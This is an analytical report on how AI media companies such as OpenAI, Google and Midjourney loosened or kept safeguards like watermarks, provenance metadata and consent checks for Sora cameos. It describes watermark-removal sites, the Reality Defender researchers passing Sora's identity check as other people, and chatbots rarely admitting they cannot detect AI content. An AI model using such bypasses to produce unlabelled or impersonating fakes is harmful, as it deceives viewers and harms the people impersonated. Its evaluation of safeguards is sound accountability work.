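Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that OpenAI's careful safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore" because "it's the lowest common denominator that matters". He was speaking in KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, published two days before OpenAI removed DALL·E 2's waiting list. Farid said that it had taken "all of an hour" to get Stable Diffusion running and that it had "zero guardrails". Stable Diffusion did have a default filter, but this makes little practical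 difference if users can turn it off.

The argument is strongest for determined people with some technical skill, who can choose the least restricted model available, and weaker for everyone else. The flood of sexualised images from Grok came more than three years after Stable Diffusion's release, long after people could make such pictures at home. Grok was more convenient because it worked inside a social network and required no installation. Limits on popular hosted tools can therefore still prevent a great deal of harm.

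### Midjourney's free trials

Companies sometimes restrict access after release. In March 2023, Midjourney ended its free trials. Its chief executive, David Holz, cited "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". The Washington Post linked the decision to realistic fake images of Donald Trump's arrest and of Pope Francis in a designer coat, which were spreading at the time.

Holz denied the link. In Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza*, he said that huge numbers of people had been opening throwaway accounts to get free images during a temporary chip shortage, which was slowing the service for paying customers. Midjourney briefly restored the trials and required an active email address, but found that this wasn't enough and stopped them again.

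This explanation is credible because it doesn't make the company look good. Holz suggested that the recent political fakes came from version 5 of the generator, which only subscribers could use, while free users had version 4. If so, ending the trials would not have stopped them. But a subscription makes it more expensive to return after a ban, and a payment may help identify an offender, so the change could have improved safety even though that wasn't its purpose.

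The restriction has lasted, with interruptions. Midjourney brought free trials back until the end of a weekend to celebrate version 5.1. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Launches Website Interface For its AI Image Generator* (2024) reported that Midjourney "temporarily" offered new users 25 free images when it opened its website to everyone in August 2024. Both exceptions coincided with launches, when a company most wants new customers. By June 2026, Midjourney's *Free Trials* page again listed no trials on Discord or the website, and only a limited one in its separate niji · journey app.

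Midjourney had a commercial reason to keep this limit, since people who want more images have to subscribe. OpenAI's waiting list and invitation codes, by contrast, turned away people who wanted to use the product. So a paywall may last longer than a waiting list, but keeping one is weak evidence of a company's commitment to safety. The same is true of xAI's decision to restrict Grok's image tools to paying users after people used them to make large numbers of sexualised images.

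## Did visible watermarks stay on?

Subscribers can also pay to avoid some safeguards, most clearly the visible watermark. OpenAI and Google both put a logo on their generators' videos to show viewers that AI had made them, but both exempted their most expensive plans. OpenAI said that all Sora 2 videos carried a watermark, but this stopped being true within about 11 days. Google kept its watermark on most users' videos for 441 days, then let almost everyone turn it off.

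### Sora: from "all outputs" to "many outputs"

When OpenAI launched the first Sora on 9 December 2024, it admitted that safeguards such as its default watermark were "imperfect". PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* pointed out that the logo sat in the bottom right corner, where anyone could crop it out. BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public* listed "download without watermark" among the benefits of ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month.

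Pro subscribers could make the most convincing videos and also publish them without OpenAI's watermark. Pro allowed 20 seconds at 1080p, while the $20 Plus plan, which required the watermark, allowed five seconds at up to 720p.

OpenAI began with a stricter rule for Sora 2. The watermark now moved around the frame, so cropping it out would have removed much of the picture. In its safety post of 30 September 2025, OpenAI wrote that "every video generated with Sora includes both visible and invisible provenance signals." It then added a sentence about all outputs "at launch", and only that sentence has a time limit. OpenAI's system card made no exception for Pro subscribers.

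The first unmarked videos came through the API, which OpenAI opened to developers on day 6. In *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, developers who tested the API reported no noticeable watermark. One guessed that OpenAI trusted developers more because they had to verify their identity and accept terms on misuse. The system card's promise did not cover the API, so these videos did not break it. But they seem to contradict the statement about "every video generated with Sora", unless "Sora" there means only the app.

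Around 11 October, Japanese time, OpenAI's Pro subscribers noticed that Sora videos they had made from text no longer carried the watermark, according to Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025). It was also gone from text-made videos created before that date. Videos made from an uploaded image still had the watermark, as did those of Plus subscribers. The blog found no official announcement.

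A technology blog that relies on users' reports is weak evidence for a date, but the exemption itself has better support. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post by someone who tested Sora 2 downloads, reports that only Pro subscribers could download videos without a watermark. The tester was mainly interested in the metadata and mentioned the exemption in passing, so had little reason to exaggerate it. *How to Download Sora Videos*, a guide from the video-editing software company Kapwing, describes a narrower exemption, in which "some Pro users" who had recorded a cameo might get an unmarked copy if they made the video from text and it showed only themselves. The guide also states that every Sora video includes a visible watermark, so it may combine information from before and after the change.

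Several days later, OpenAI was still describing the watermark without mentioning an exception. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked OpenAI how it was preventing people from using Sora to spread them. "We add visible, moving watermarks and C2PA metadata," the spokesperson Niko Felix replied, referring to downloaded videos. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) published the answer in *OpenAI's Sora* on 17 October, about six days after Pro subscribers had noticed the change. The answer was true of most users' downloads, but readers would have thought it applied to all of them.

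OpenAI had changed its public wording by 23 March 2026. In a new safety post, it wrote that "many outputs" carried moving watermarks, which now included the creator's name. It did not say which outputs lacked them or that the rule had once been stricter. It also kept its old sentence saying that every video includes visible signals, which contradicts the new one unless OpenAI counts something other than a watermark as a visible signal. OpenAI weakened the Sora 2 watermark around day 11 without announcing it, and revised its wording more than five months later.

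The March post made one firmer commitment. OpenAI had just started letting users animate photos of family and friends, and it said these videos "will always have watermarks upon sharing". A strict rule made sense here because the people in the photos had not recorded their own consent. But it is unclear from "upon sharing" whether users could download an unmarked copy and post it elsewhere. The product closed 34 days later, so the commitment was only briefly tested.

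### Google added its watermark late

Google released its video generator Veo 3 with only the hidden SynthID watermark, and added a visible one on 30 May 2025, when subscribers were already using the model. *We’re bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (Google, 2025) described the visible watermark as "an additional step to help people identify AI-generated content". From the same day, members of the Ultra plan, which cost $249.99 a month, could make videos without the visible watermark in Flow, Google's tool for AI filmmakers.

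Kumar (2025), in *Google Veo 3 coming to India soon*, described the new watermark in the lower right corner as "very subtle and easy to miss". It still tightened the safeguards, because ordinary viewers previously had no visible sign that a video was AI-generated.

Google's rules for still images changed more often. The table shows the main steps for both kinds of media.

| Date | Google's rule | Exempt |
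|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google experiments with a visible watermark on Gemini's images | – |
| 30 May 2025 | Visible watermark on Veo videos | Ultra members using Flow |
| Later in 2025 | Visible watermark on all images made or edited in the Gemini app | Nobody |
| 20 November 2025 | Visible watermark on images from the new Nano Banana Pro model | Ultra subscribers and Google AI Studio |
| 14 August 2026 | Users of Gemini and Flow can turn the watermark off | Everyone, except where the law requires a watermark |

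When Google added the original Nano Banana image model to the Gemini app, its announcement, *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, promised both a visible and a hidden watermark on all images "to clearly show they are AI-generated". The sentence did not limit the promise to launch or exempt subscribers.

Google introduced the exemption with its next model, Nano Banana Pro. In the announcement, reproduced in TechBuzz Ireland's *Google Introduces Nano Banana Pro*, Google said it would remove the visible watermark for Ultra subscribers because they needed "a clean visual canvas for professional work". It would keep the watermark, a small star that Google calls the sparkle, for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a further exemption for AI Studio, Google's service for software developers. Google weakened its rule, but it announced the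 change and explained who was affected and why.

#### When the watermark became the fault

Some users saw the visible watermark as a malfunction. In *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, Lashari complained that the star was ruining work that passed an image from one tool to another. If a filmmaker generated a still picture and then asked Flow to turn it into a video, Flow treated the star as an object in the scene, so it could move or warp from frame to frame. Programmers use "regression" for an update that breaks something that used to work, and Lashari's complaint was fair because the hidden watermark had not caused this problem.

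According to a reply to the post, the star appeared on images from AI Studio, but a developer could remove it by linking a paid API key. So the exemption for AI Studio seems to have depended on payment too, at least for a time.

Ultra subscribers made a similar complaint in March 2026, when the watermark reappeared on their videos. PiunikaWeb's *Google One AI Ultra users report Veo watermark appearing on videos* (2026) reported that people in several regions were affected. An adviser on Google's support forum said an update on 5 March had caused Google's system to sometimes treat Ultra subscribers as Pro users and add the watermark. The adviser also suggested that users in the European Union and the United Kingdom might be seeing watermarks required by the EU's AI Act, though the United Kingdom is not in the EU. PiunikaWeb cited no confirmation of either explanation from Google.

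If the adviser was right about the update, the system failed in the safer direction, adding a watermark whenever it couldn't determine the user's plan. Subscribers still had good reason to complain, because Google had sold them a plan advertised as free of watermarks. Viewers of unmarked videos had no comparable claim, since they had bought nothing from Google, and most would never know that a watermark was missing.

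### Google's August 2026 change

In July 2026, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of Gemini, asked users for their biggest complaints. Thousands replied, and Woodward published a list of the ten most popular requests, which included removing the watermark from Gemini's images, according to Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Android Authority found an unfinished "Watermark settings" option in the code of the Google app.

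On 14 August, Google introduced a setting that lets users remove the visible watermark from images, videos and songs made with Gemini. Thurrott (2026) reported that Google would add it to the Search app soon. Google mentioned no subscription requirement in its announcement. Users who leave the setting on still get the watermark, according to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026). Google doesn't offer the choice in countries that require visible watermarks by law, such as China.

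Google's November promise to keep the watermark for free and Pro users lasted 267 days. Google openly announced that it was ending this on the day the rollout began, which OpenAI had not done with Sora 2. But Woodward said "Papercut fixed", presenting the watermark as a minor annoyance.

#### Can a hidden watermark do the same job?

Woodward also defended the change on safety grounds, writing in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026), "We're striking a balance here between creative control and safety." SynthID and C2PA metadata would remain in every file to show that AI had made it, and anyone with doubts about a picture could upload it to Gemini and ask. This is better than removing every trace, and a user can't simply crop a hidden watermark out of a corner.

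Viewers who suspect nothing won't think to check for a hidden watermark. BGR raised this objection in May 2025, when Google was still experimenting with the visible watermark, writing that most users "won't know how to detect" the hidden kind or won't care. TechRadar's reporter expected the new setting to make AI content "trickier than ever to spot".

Google had accepted this reasoning when it added the visible watermark. Every Veo video already carried SynthID in May 2025, but the company still thought viewers needed an additional step. In November it said the sparkle made images "even more easy to detect". By August 2026 Gemini could check files, which made checking easier, but Google gave no figures in its announcement on how many viewers did so. Without those figures, there is little basis for saying the hidden watermark had made the visible one unnecessary.

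A stronger defence of the change is that Google's watermark was protecting few people. It was small and easy to remove, and Google's competitors did not use one. Android Authority wrote in July that ChatGPT "no longer" put a visible watermark on its images and that Midjourney and services based on Stable Diffusion had none either. (This implies that OpenAI once marked its images, but the article doesn't say when it stopped.) OpenAI now tells users to look for SynthID and Content Credentials instead. If people can get unmarked pictures from ChatGPT, Google loses customers by adding a logo and prevents very little deception.

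This argument is reasonable for any one company, but every company can cite the others' unmarked images as a reason to drop its own watermark, until no visible watermarks are left. TechRadar described the result neutrally, as putting Gemini "on a par with ChatGPT". The exception for countries with labelling laws suggests that such laws might interrupt this process, because a rule that binds all the companies removes the competitive advantage of unmarked images.

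### Why do paying customers lose the watermark first?

OpenAI and Google both introduced visible watermarks as a protection for viewers, but their own customers noticed them most, finding a logo on work they wanted to sell or show to clients. Both companies then offered watermark-free output as a benefit of their most expensive plan, so the watermark also showed that a user had bought a cheaper one.

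Users of the first Sora complained in *SORA : Why Watermarks Devalue AI Products and Should Be Removed* that the watermark, on top of reduced resolution, made them feel they had paid for a "crippled" product. After Sora 2 was released, a Pro subscriber on OpenAI's forum threatened to cancel in ten days if the watermark stayed, and called it fraudulent to sell a professional plan whose videos no professional could use. Another user expected OpenAI to remove it "eventually like the first model". OpenAI hasn't said whether such complaints influenced its decision in October, but it had a financial reason to listen to people paying $200 a month.

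Reviewers also adopted the customers' point of view. *Sora (OpenAI) review* (Amjid, 2026) rated Sora "not safe on free", meaning that users could not safely make money from the videos. It rated only the $200 plan as safe, because downloads on that plan did not carry the visible watermark that OpenAI had introduced as a safety measure. The review gives 13 June 2026 as the date of its last check, seven weeks after the Sora app closed, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI was offering at that time, though still good evidence of how the market had come to judge watermarks.

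The professionals' complaint has some merit. An advertising agency can't easily deliver a film with another company's logo moving across it, and a film that nobody would mistake for real footage may not need a label. Companies also have some reason to trust paying users. Like Midjourney's subscribers, they are easier to identify and lose more if they are banned, and there are fewer of them to monitor.

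But a $200 price is more likely to stop a teenager making a joke video than someone running a fraud, who can treat it as a business expense. Rachel Tobac, the chief executive of the security firm SocialProof Security, showed 404 Media fakes that included a video of a child begging their parents for bail money. If one family paid, the swindler could recover the cost of the subscription many times over. A political campaign that wanted a realistic attack video could also afford the plan.

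Users on OpenAI's forum proposed conditions for removing the watermark that would have addressed the risk of misuse better than charging for removal, which mainly raises revenue. One suggested a switch for Pro users who had passed an identity check, with a warning that they would be legally liable and permanently banned for misuse. A business customer offered to prove their identity, supply company documents and sign an undertaking. Such conditions would not stop every fraud.

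The companies also have a commercial reason to keep the watermark on cheaper plans, because a logo on a popular video is free advertising. This may be why watermarks stayed longer on free and low-cost plans, and it makes their persistence there weaker evidence of concern for viewers. It also means a company may care less about the watermark once its product is well known.

### What does a removable watermark still achieve?

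Within about a week of Sora 2's launch, half a dozen websites offered to remove its watermark. 404 Media tested three of them for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the watermark in seconds. Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at Berkeley, called this "predictable" because the same thing had happened with earlier generators. If anyone can remove the watermark, it may seem unimportant whether the company removes it for paying customers.

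OpenAI's decision to let Pro subscribers download Sora videos without a watermark still matters even though free tools can remove the logo, partly because those tools can leave traces. When NewsGuard put a Sora video through one, the result was slightly blurred where the logo had been. An unsuspecting viewer might miss the blur, but an investigator could find it. The official downloads have no such flaw, so they make better fakes than the removal sites can produce.

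Many people who post AI videos aren't trying to deceive anyone and won't bother to look for a removal site. Tobac thought that watermarks and metadata would "not stop dedicated bad actors" but could still work for less persistent users, and called a watermark "the bare minimum" for a company that wants to limit harm. Farid also thought that companies should keep using them. On this view, a watermark is useful because it is on by default and takes some effort to remove, but a switch in the settings menu eliminates that effort.

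Viewers may not understand a watermark even when it stays on. NewsGuard found three Sora videos that appeared to show police pepper-spraying Antifa protesters in October 2025. All three still had the Sora logo, but many users seem to have believed them, and they drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. Part of the problem may be that some people don't know what the logo means. One user on OpenAI's forum had asked people what the Sora watermark was, and they either had no idea or thought it was the logo of a video-editing program. This was an informal survey of unknown size, but the mistake is understandable, since the words "made with AI" would be clearer to a stranger than a cartoon cloud with eyes or a small star.

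Viewers who do recognise the logo can also draw the wrong conclusion. Once they expect AI videos to carry one, they may trust an unmarked fake more than they would if watermarks didn't exist. A video of a woman proposing marriage to a stranger on the subway, which Tobac identified as AI-generated, circulated on TikTok without a watermark, and one copy received almost 5 million likes. Roboin Blog also reported that people had released tools for adding a Sora watermark to ordinary videos, which would let someone pass off genuine footage as fake.

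A visible watermark probably still helps fact-checkers and commenters identify an AI-generated video quickly, even when the first viewers miss it, but this benefit is hard to measure. How much protection was lost in August 2026 depends mainly on how many Gemini users turned the watermark off and how many of them would otherwise have cropped it out. Because SynthID stays in the file either way, Google could estimate the loss by sampling Gemini images posted online before and after 14 August and counting how many still had the sparkle.

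## Did hidden marks stay in the files, and do they reach viewers?

Hidden marks have spread since launch, while visible watermarks have become optional. OpenAI began putting C2PA metadata on its images in 2024 and added Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026. Google started with SynthID and later added C2PA metadata. But the marks reach few viewers, because social media platforms often delete the metadata and label only some AI content.

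### How C2PA metadata works

An image file stores its pixels in one block and can hold text, such as the camera model, in others. C2PA metadata is a record in one of those text blocks. When the generator makes a picture, it writes the tool's name and a note that AI was involved into the record. It also adds a hash, a short code calculated from the picture that would change if anybody altered the picture. The company's software then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.

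To check the file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the company's public key to confirm the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted companies. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

The signature exposes changes, but anyone can delete the whole record and leave no sign that anything is missing. Social media sites often delete the record to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy, according to Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. A site that re-encodes an upload may not copy the old metadata into the new file. Resizing, converting the file or taking a screenshot can also remove the record, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges.

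### How SynthID works

SynthID puts its signal in the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google trains together. The encoder very slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder scores a picture for the presence of the signal.

During training, software crops, compresses, recolours or otherwise alters marked and unmarked pictures, and the decoder has to tell which are marked. This pushes the encoder towards a signal that survives such changes. Training must also keep the perceived difference between the original picture and the marked one below a fixed limit. A higher limit would allow a more durable watermark, but people would be more likely to see it.

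After training, the developers choose the score above which the decoder reports a watermark. A lower threshold catches more marked pictures but also causes more false alarms. The watermark can also carry a short message, which is 136 bits in the version Google offers to partners. That is enough to identify the company whose generator made the picture, but it holds much less detail than a C2PA record.

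Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photos with 30 kinds of everyday alteration. At the most severe settings, the decoder found 99.72 percent of the watermarks while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures. The best competing system found 83.37 percent at the same false-alarm rate. SynthID did worst on combinations of alterations, finding 98.06 percent.

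These are Google's own results, and they cover ordinary edits rather than deliberate attacks. An attacker may want to remove the watermark from a fake, or add one to a genuine photo to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, so they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive. Indicator reported that by May 2026 some websites claimed to remove SynthID. Google maintains that no such method works, according to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*. Google and the websites each have an interest in what they claim, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

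Detectors can miss hidden marks even when nobody has tried to remove them. In summer 2026, the broadcasters' association EBU reviewed public checking tools and found that SynthID's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image. The EBU also cites a Reuters test from July in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta said that heavy cropping could destroy the signal from its hidden watermark, Content Seal.

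### Which companies added marks?

OpenAI attached C2PA metadata first to DALL·E 3 images and later to Sora videos. It had also announced a hidden watermark for DALL·E 3 images, but Gowal and colleagues noted in October 2025 that it had not released one. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI adopted the hidden watermark SynthID for images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It extended SynthID to audio on 31 July.

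Google announced SynthID in August 2023 and added C2PA metadata, a hidden mark, to its Nano Banana images more than two years later. Kohli and Richardson (2025) wrote in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* on 20 November 2025 that images from Nano Banana Pro would carry the metadata in the Gemini app, Google Ads and Vertex AI, Google's service for business developers. Google exempted its highest-paying subscribers from the visible mark on the same day.

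In May 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs said they would also adopt SynthID. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reported that when Google opened its detector to the public in October, the site listed Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as companies whose content it could recognise. ElevenLabs was not listed. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that the detector would work with Apple's models "soon".

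Google says it had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025, 20 billion by that November and 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. These totals suggest rapid growth, but they may not all count the same thing. Gowal and colleagues give a figure of ten billion "images and video frames", and by that measure a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second could count as 240 items. The totals also don't show what share of all AI content carries a mark.

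Regulation prompted some of the growth. In October 2026, OpenAI extended its marking to text in the European Union, saying this was to comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Where the marks are missing

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked in 2025 whether 50 widely used image generators marked their pictures. They made at least two pictures with each, searched the files for metadata and for any hidden watermark that had a public detector, and read the companies' documentation. Only 19 of the 50 used a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. The researchers could have missed a secret watermark, and they did the study before OpenAI adopted SynthID.

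Companies that built their own models did best, with all but Craiyon and Leonardo.Ai among the ten marking their images. Marks were much less common among apps that used another company's model, and the researchers found none in images from Freepik, Pixlr or Fotor. They also found none in images from five open models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, that they ran through the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Stability AI's code includes a hidden watermark, but apps that use the model don't necessarily apply it.

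OpenAI's Sora 2 had a similar gap. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that videos from the API lacked both C2PA metadata and the visible watermark. It is unclear whether API videos had the metadata by March 2026, when OpenAI wrote that "all Sora videos" did.

C2PA metadata seems to have lasted in the Sora app. The Washington Post confirmed in October 2025 that a Sora video contained it, and OpenAI repeated its promise to include it on day 174, about a month before closing the app. This makes the metadata more durable than the visible watermark, which Pro subscribers could avoid after about 11 days. OpenAI also had less to lose by keeping the metadata, since customers couldn't see it and had little reason to complain.

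OpenAI has since qualified its statement about still images. In June 2026 it said on its help page that images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API included both SynthID and C2PA metadata. By late summer it said only that "supported images" did, and that coverage could vary by product, model, file type and "export path". OpenAI may only have been correcting a sentence that was too broad. But the page doesn't list the unsupported products, so an outsider can't tell whether an unmarked image is an expected exception or a failure.

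### What did viewers see?

A platform can read a hidden mark when a user uploads a file and then show viewers a label. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 by posting one Sora video on eight social platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where viewers had to click to find them. All eight platforms removed the C2PA metadata, so nobody who downloaded the video from them could use that metadata to trace its origin.

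One video can't show how often platforms fail. The investigative publication Indicator ran a larger audit the same month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

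Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, analysed why the results differed.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
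| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some of Meta's |

Much of the problem was incompatible metadata. Meta labelled its images as AI-made in an older, unsigned metadata field, which LinkedIn ignored. Instagram seemed to read that field but not C2PA. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's version. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised content from two of the three companies, which fits their identical scores of 67 percent. IPTC recommended that generators use both the older field and C2PA, a simple change that would have helped several platforms.

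Every platform except Instagram improved between the audits, although Indicator used a smaller sample the second time. Indicator also found that the result could depend on the device used for the upload, so viewers may see a label on one copy of an AI video but not on another.

#### Meta and the video of Haifa

In a case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, an AI video spread on Facebook without an automatic label. A page posted the video, which supposedly showed destroyed buildings in Haifa, during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. It received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but no one at Meta reviewed it and no label appeared.

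The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) explains that Meta could automatically label only still images. For video, it relied on uploaders to disclose AI use, which people who want to deceive have no reason to do. The Board ruled that Meta should have added a label warning of a high risk of deception. It also told the company to put C2PA metadata and hidden watermarks in everything its own AI tools produced.

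Platforms have a legitimate reason to be cautious about labelling. Meta once labelled images "Made by AI" when the metadata mentioned AI, but photographers complained that the label also appeared on photos they had only edited in Photoshop. Meta changed the label to "AI Info", according to Weatherbed in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*. The complaints justify a more precise label, but they don't explain why platforms deleted the metadata or showed no label on videos made entirely by AI.

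### Checking a file yourself

Viewers who see no label can look for a hidden mark themselves. Weatherbed explains that to check for C2PA metadata, they have to save the file and upload it to a checking site, or install a browser extension. This works only if the metadata is still in the file, and no platform kept it in The Washington Post's test.

SynthID is more likely to stay in a file, but for more than two years the public had no way to check for it. Google first let anyone check images in the Gemini app on 20 November 2025. In May 2026 Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told The Verge that the company had scrapped plans for a separate checking site, but Google opened one in October.

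Wider access also creates a security risk, because an attacker with unlimited use of a detector can keep testing whether a watermark is gone. The new site has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software.

Other companies' tools are narrower. OpenAI's tool checks images, audio and PDF documents for OpenAI's marks, but it doesn't support video. Because OpenAI kept its tools for tracing Sora videos internal, the public has no official way to identify a Sora clip that has lost its metadata and visible watermark. Meta and TikTok also released detectors in 2026, each designed for the company's own content. Someone with a video of unknown origin may have to try several sites.

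#### Why a clean result proves nothing

If a detector finds no mark, that doesn't show that a picture is genuine. The picture may come from a generator that adds no marks, it may have been made before the generator's developer began adding them, or editing may have destroyed the mark. OpenAI mentions the last two possibilities but not the first, because its tool is meant only to identify OpenAI's own content.

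The share of AI pictures that carry a watermark can matter more than how accurately a detector finds it. Suppose 100 AI pictures are circulating, 60 of them from generators that use SynthID, and a detector finds the watermark in 59. It will find nothing in the other 41, because 40 of them never had a SynthID watermark and the detector missed one. People who want to deceive can also choose a generator that doesn't add watermarks, so the pictures that most need checking may be the least likely to have one.

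A positive result on Google's site means that AI probably generated or edited the file, so a real photo with a small AI edit can get the same result as a fully generated image. Unmarked files can also trigger false alarms. At the 0.1 percent rate in Google DeepMind's test, a million checks of such files would produce about 1,000. Google says false alarms are very rare, but Rijo found no accuracy figures in the material published with the site.

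Chatbots can make a check that finds no watermark sound more conclusive than it is. When a user asks Gemini whether AI made an image, it looks for SynthID and also uses "its own reasoning", according to Kohli and Richardson. The user may not know whether the answer is based on a detected watermark or a guess. When NewsGuard asked chatbots whether videos were AI-made, Gemini's answers mentioned its inability to detect AI content in only 10 percent of tests, and ChatGPT's did so in 2.5 percent.

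### Can hidden marks replace visible ones?

Google defended making its visible watermark optional by saying that the hidden marks remain. OpenAI takes a similar approach to still images. Its help page tells users who want a visible watermark to ask for one in the prompt, which someone making a fake won't do.

The argument has some merit, because a platform that detects SynthID could show viewers a label in plain words. Research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, cited by The Washington Post, found that labels help people recognise AI content. Long after the first upload, a hidden mark can also help a journalist or court find out where a picture came from.

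But few people check for the marks. By May 2026, people had used verification in the Gemini app 50 million times, while Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked items, and some checks must have been of unmarked files. Google says usage has since grown to a million requests a day. The ratio understates the benefit because one check by a fact-checker can inform many people, but most viewers will have seen a picture before any correction reaches them.

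Adobe leads the promotion of Content Credentials, but Andy Parsons, who runs its content authenticity work, agreed with critics that relying only on signed metadata or only on invisible watermarks may not prevent the spread of misinformation. Using both makes a mark more likely to survive, but viewers still depend on a platform to show them a label.

Hidden marks could replace visible ones for most viewers only if platforms checked uploads automatically. This has become easier. Google introduced an API for detecting AI content in May 2026, and in July OpenAI offered one that checks for OpenAI's own marks. A platform could use them to label a picture even after its C2PA metadata was gone. Indicator's last audit took place two months before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so it can't show whether any platform now does this. Auditors could test this by posting SynthID-marked images without their metadata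 and counting how many get a label.

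## Did the rule that people must consent to their likeness hold?

OpenAI tried to protect private people in Sora 2 by requiring their consent. At launch, users could put themselves in videos only by recording a cameo, and they couldn't upload photos of people. OpenAI kept the cameo rules until Sora closed and made some of them stricter, although a deepfake-detection company had passed the identity check while posing as other people. OpenAI dropped the photo ban within 174 days and from then on accepted the uploader's statement that everyone in the picture had agreed.

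### How cameos worked

To make a cameo, users recorded themselves from several angles and spoke on camera (Michigan Public, 2025). The recording gave the model a face and voice to copy. It also let OpenAI run a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a live person, not a photo or an old clip, is in front of the camera. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that OpenAI also used this step to verify that users consented to appear in their friends' videos.

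Users then chose who else could use their cameo, and could later revoke access or delete any video made with it, including other people's drafts. Seeing the drafts was an advantage, because most victims of a fake learn about it only after someone publishes it. But deleting a video from Sora did not remove copies that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI told users that "you are in control of your likeness end-to-end with Sora". In its safety post the same day, it more cautiously called end-to-end control "our goal". By 23 March 2026, it had dropped the phrase and wrote instead that it had created the feature "to give you strong control". The specific rights to control and revoke access did not change.

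### Passing the identity check as someone else

All these rights depended on the identity check. OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a cameo, so anyone who could record a cameo as someone else could get around the block. Sora would also treat the impostor as the cameo's owner, so the real person could not see drafts or revoke permission.

Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, said it got past the check within 24 hours. Its researchers posed as chief executives and entertainers, using public footage from interviews and company earnings calls. Ostrovsky reported on 20 October 2025 that they succeeded with every person they tried to impersonate. The article doesn't give the number of people or attempts, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

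Reality Defender is a deepfake-detection company, so it had a commercial interest in this result. But OpenAI's response makes the result more credible, because its spokesperson didn't deny that the attempts had worked. The spokesperson told Ostrovsky that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" to try to bypass the protections, and that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse.

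OpenAI and Reality Defender disagreed about how much skill the test required. OpenAI described the system as sophisticated, in which case the check would still have stopped most pranksters and bullies. Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, said the tools were available off the shelf and that "any smart 10th grader" could figure them out. If he was right, the check gave people little more than what he called a "plausible sense of security". An independent test by people without specialist training would have helped to settle this.

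A check that can be beaten still has some value, because an impostor needs more than a photo to pass it. But the check was too weak to justify the claim of end-to-end control, especially for well-known people, who have hours of footage online.

### Agreeing to appear, but not to every script

Cameos also caused trouble when the identity check worked as intended. A user who let everyone use their cameo had agreed to appear in videos, but not to say whatever a stranger typed. According to Creative Bloq, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expected people to make their cameos either public or private, but found that many were happy for others to use their likeness as long as it didn't say things they found offensive or "deeply problematic".

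On 5 October 2025, five days after launch, OpenAI began letting users restrict what their cameos could do. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said users could write instructions, such as keeping a cameo out of political videos or stopping it from saying a particular word. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* reported that users could also set style guidelines for their likeness, and described the new controls as a response to criticism of abusive deepfakes.

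OpenAI clearly tightened this safeguard and announced the change. It responded within a week to a problem its users had reported. The company had less to lose from this than from tightening most safeguards, because the app depended on users putting each other in videos, and people who trust the controls are more likely to make their cameos public.

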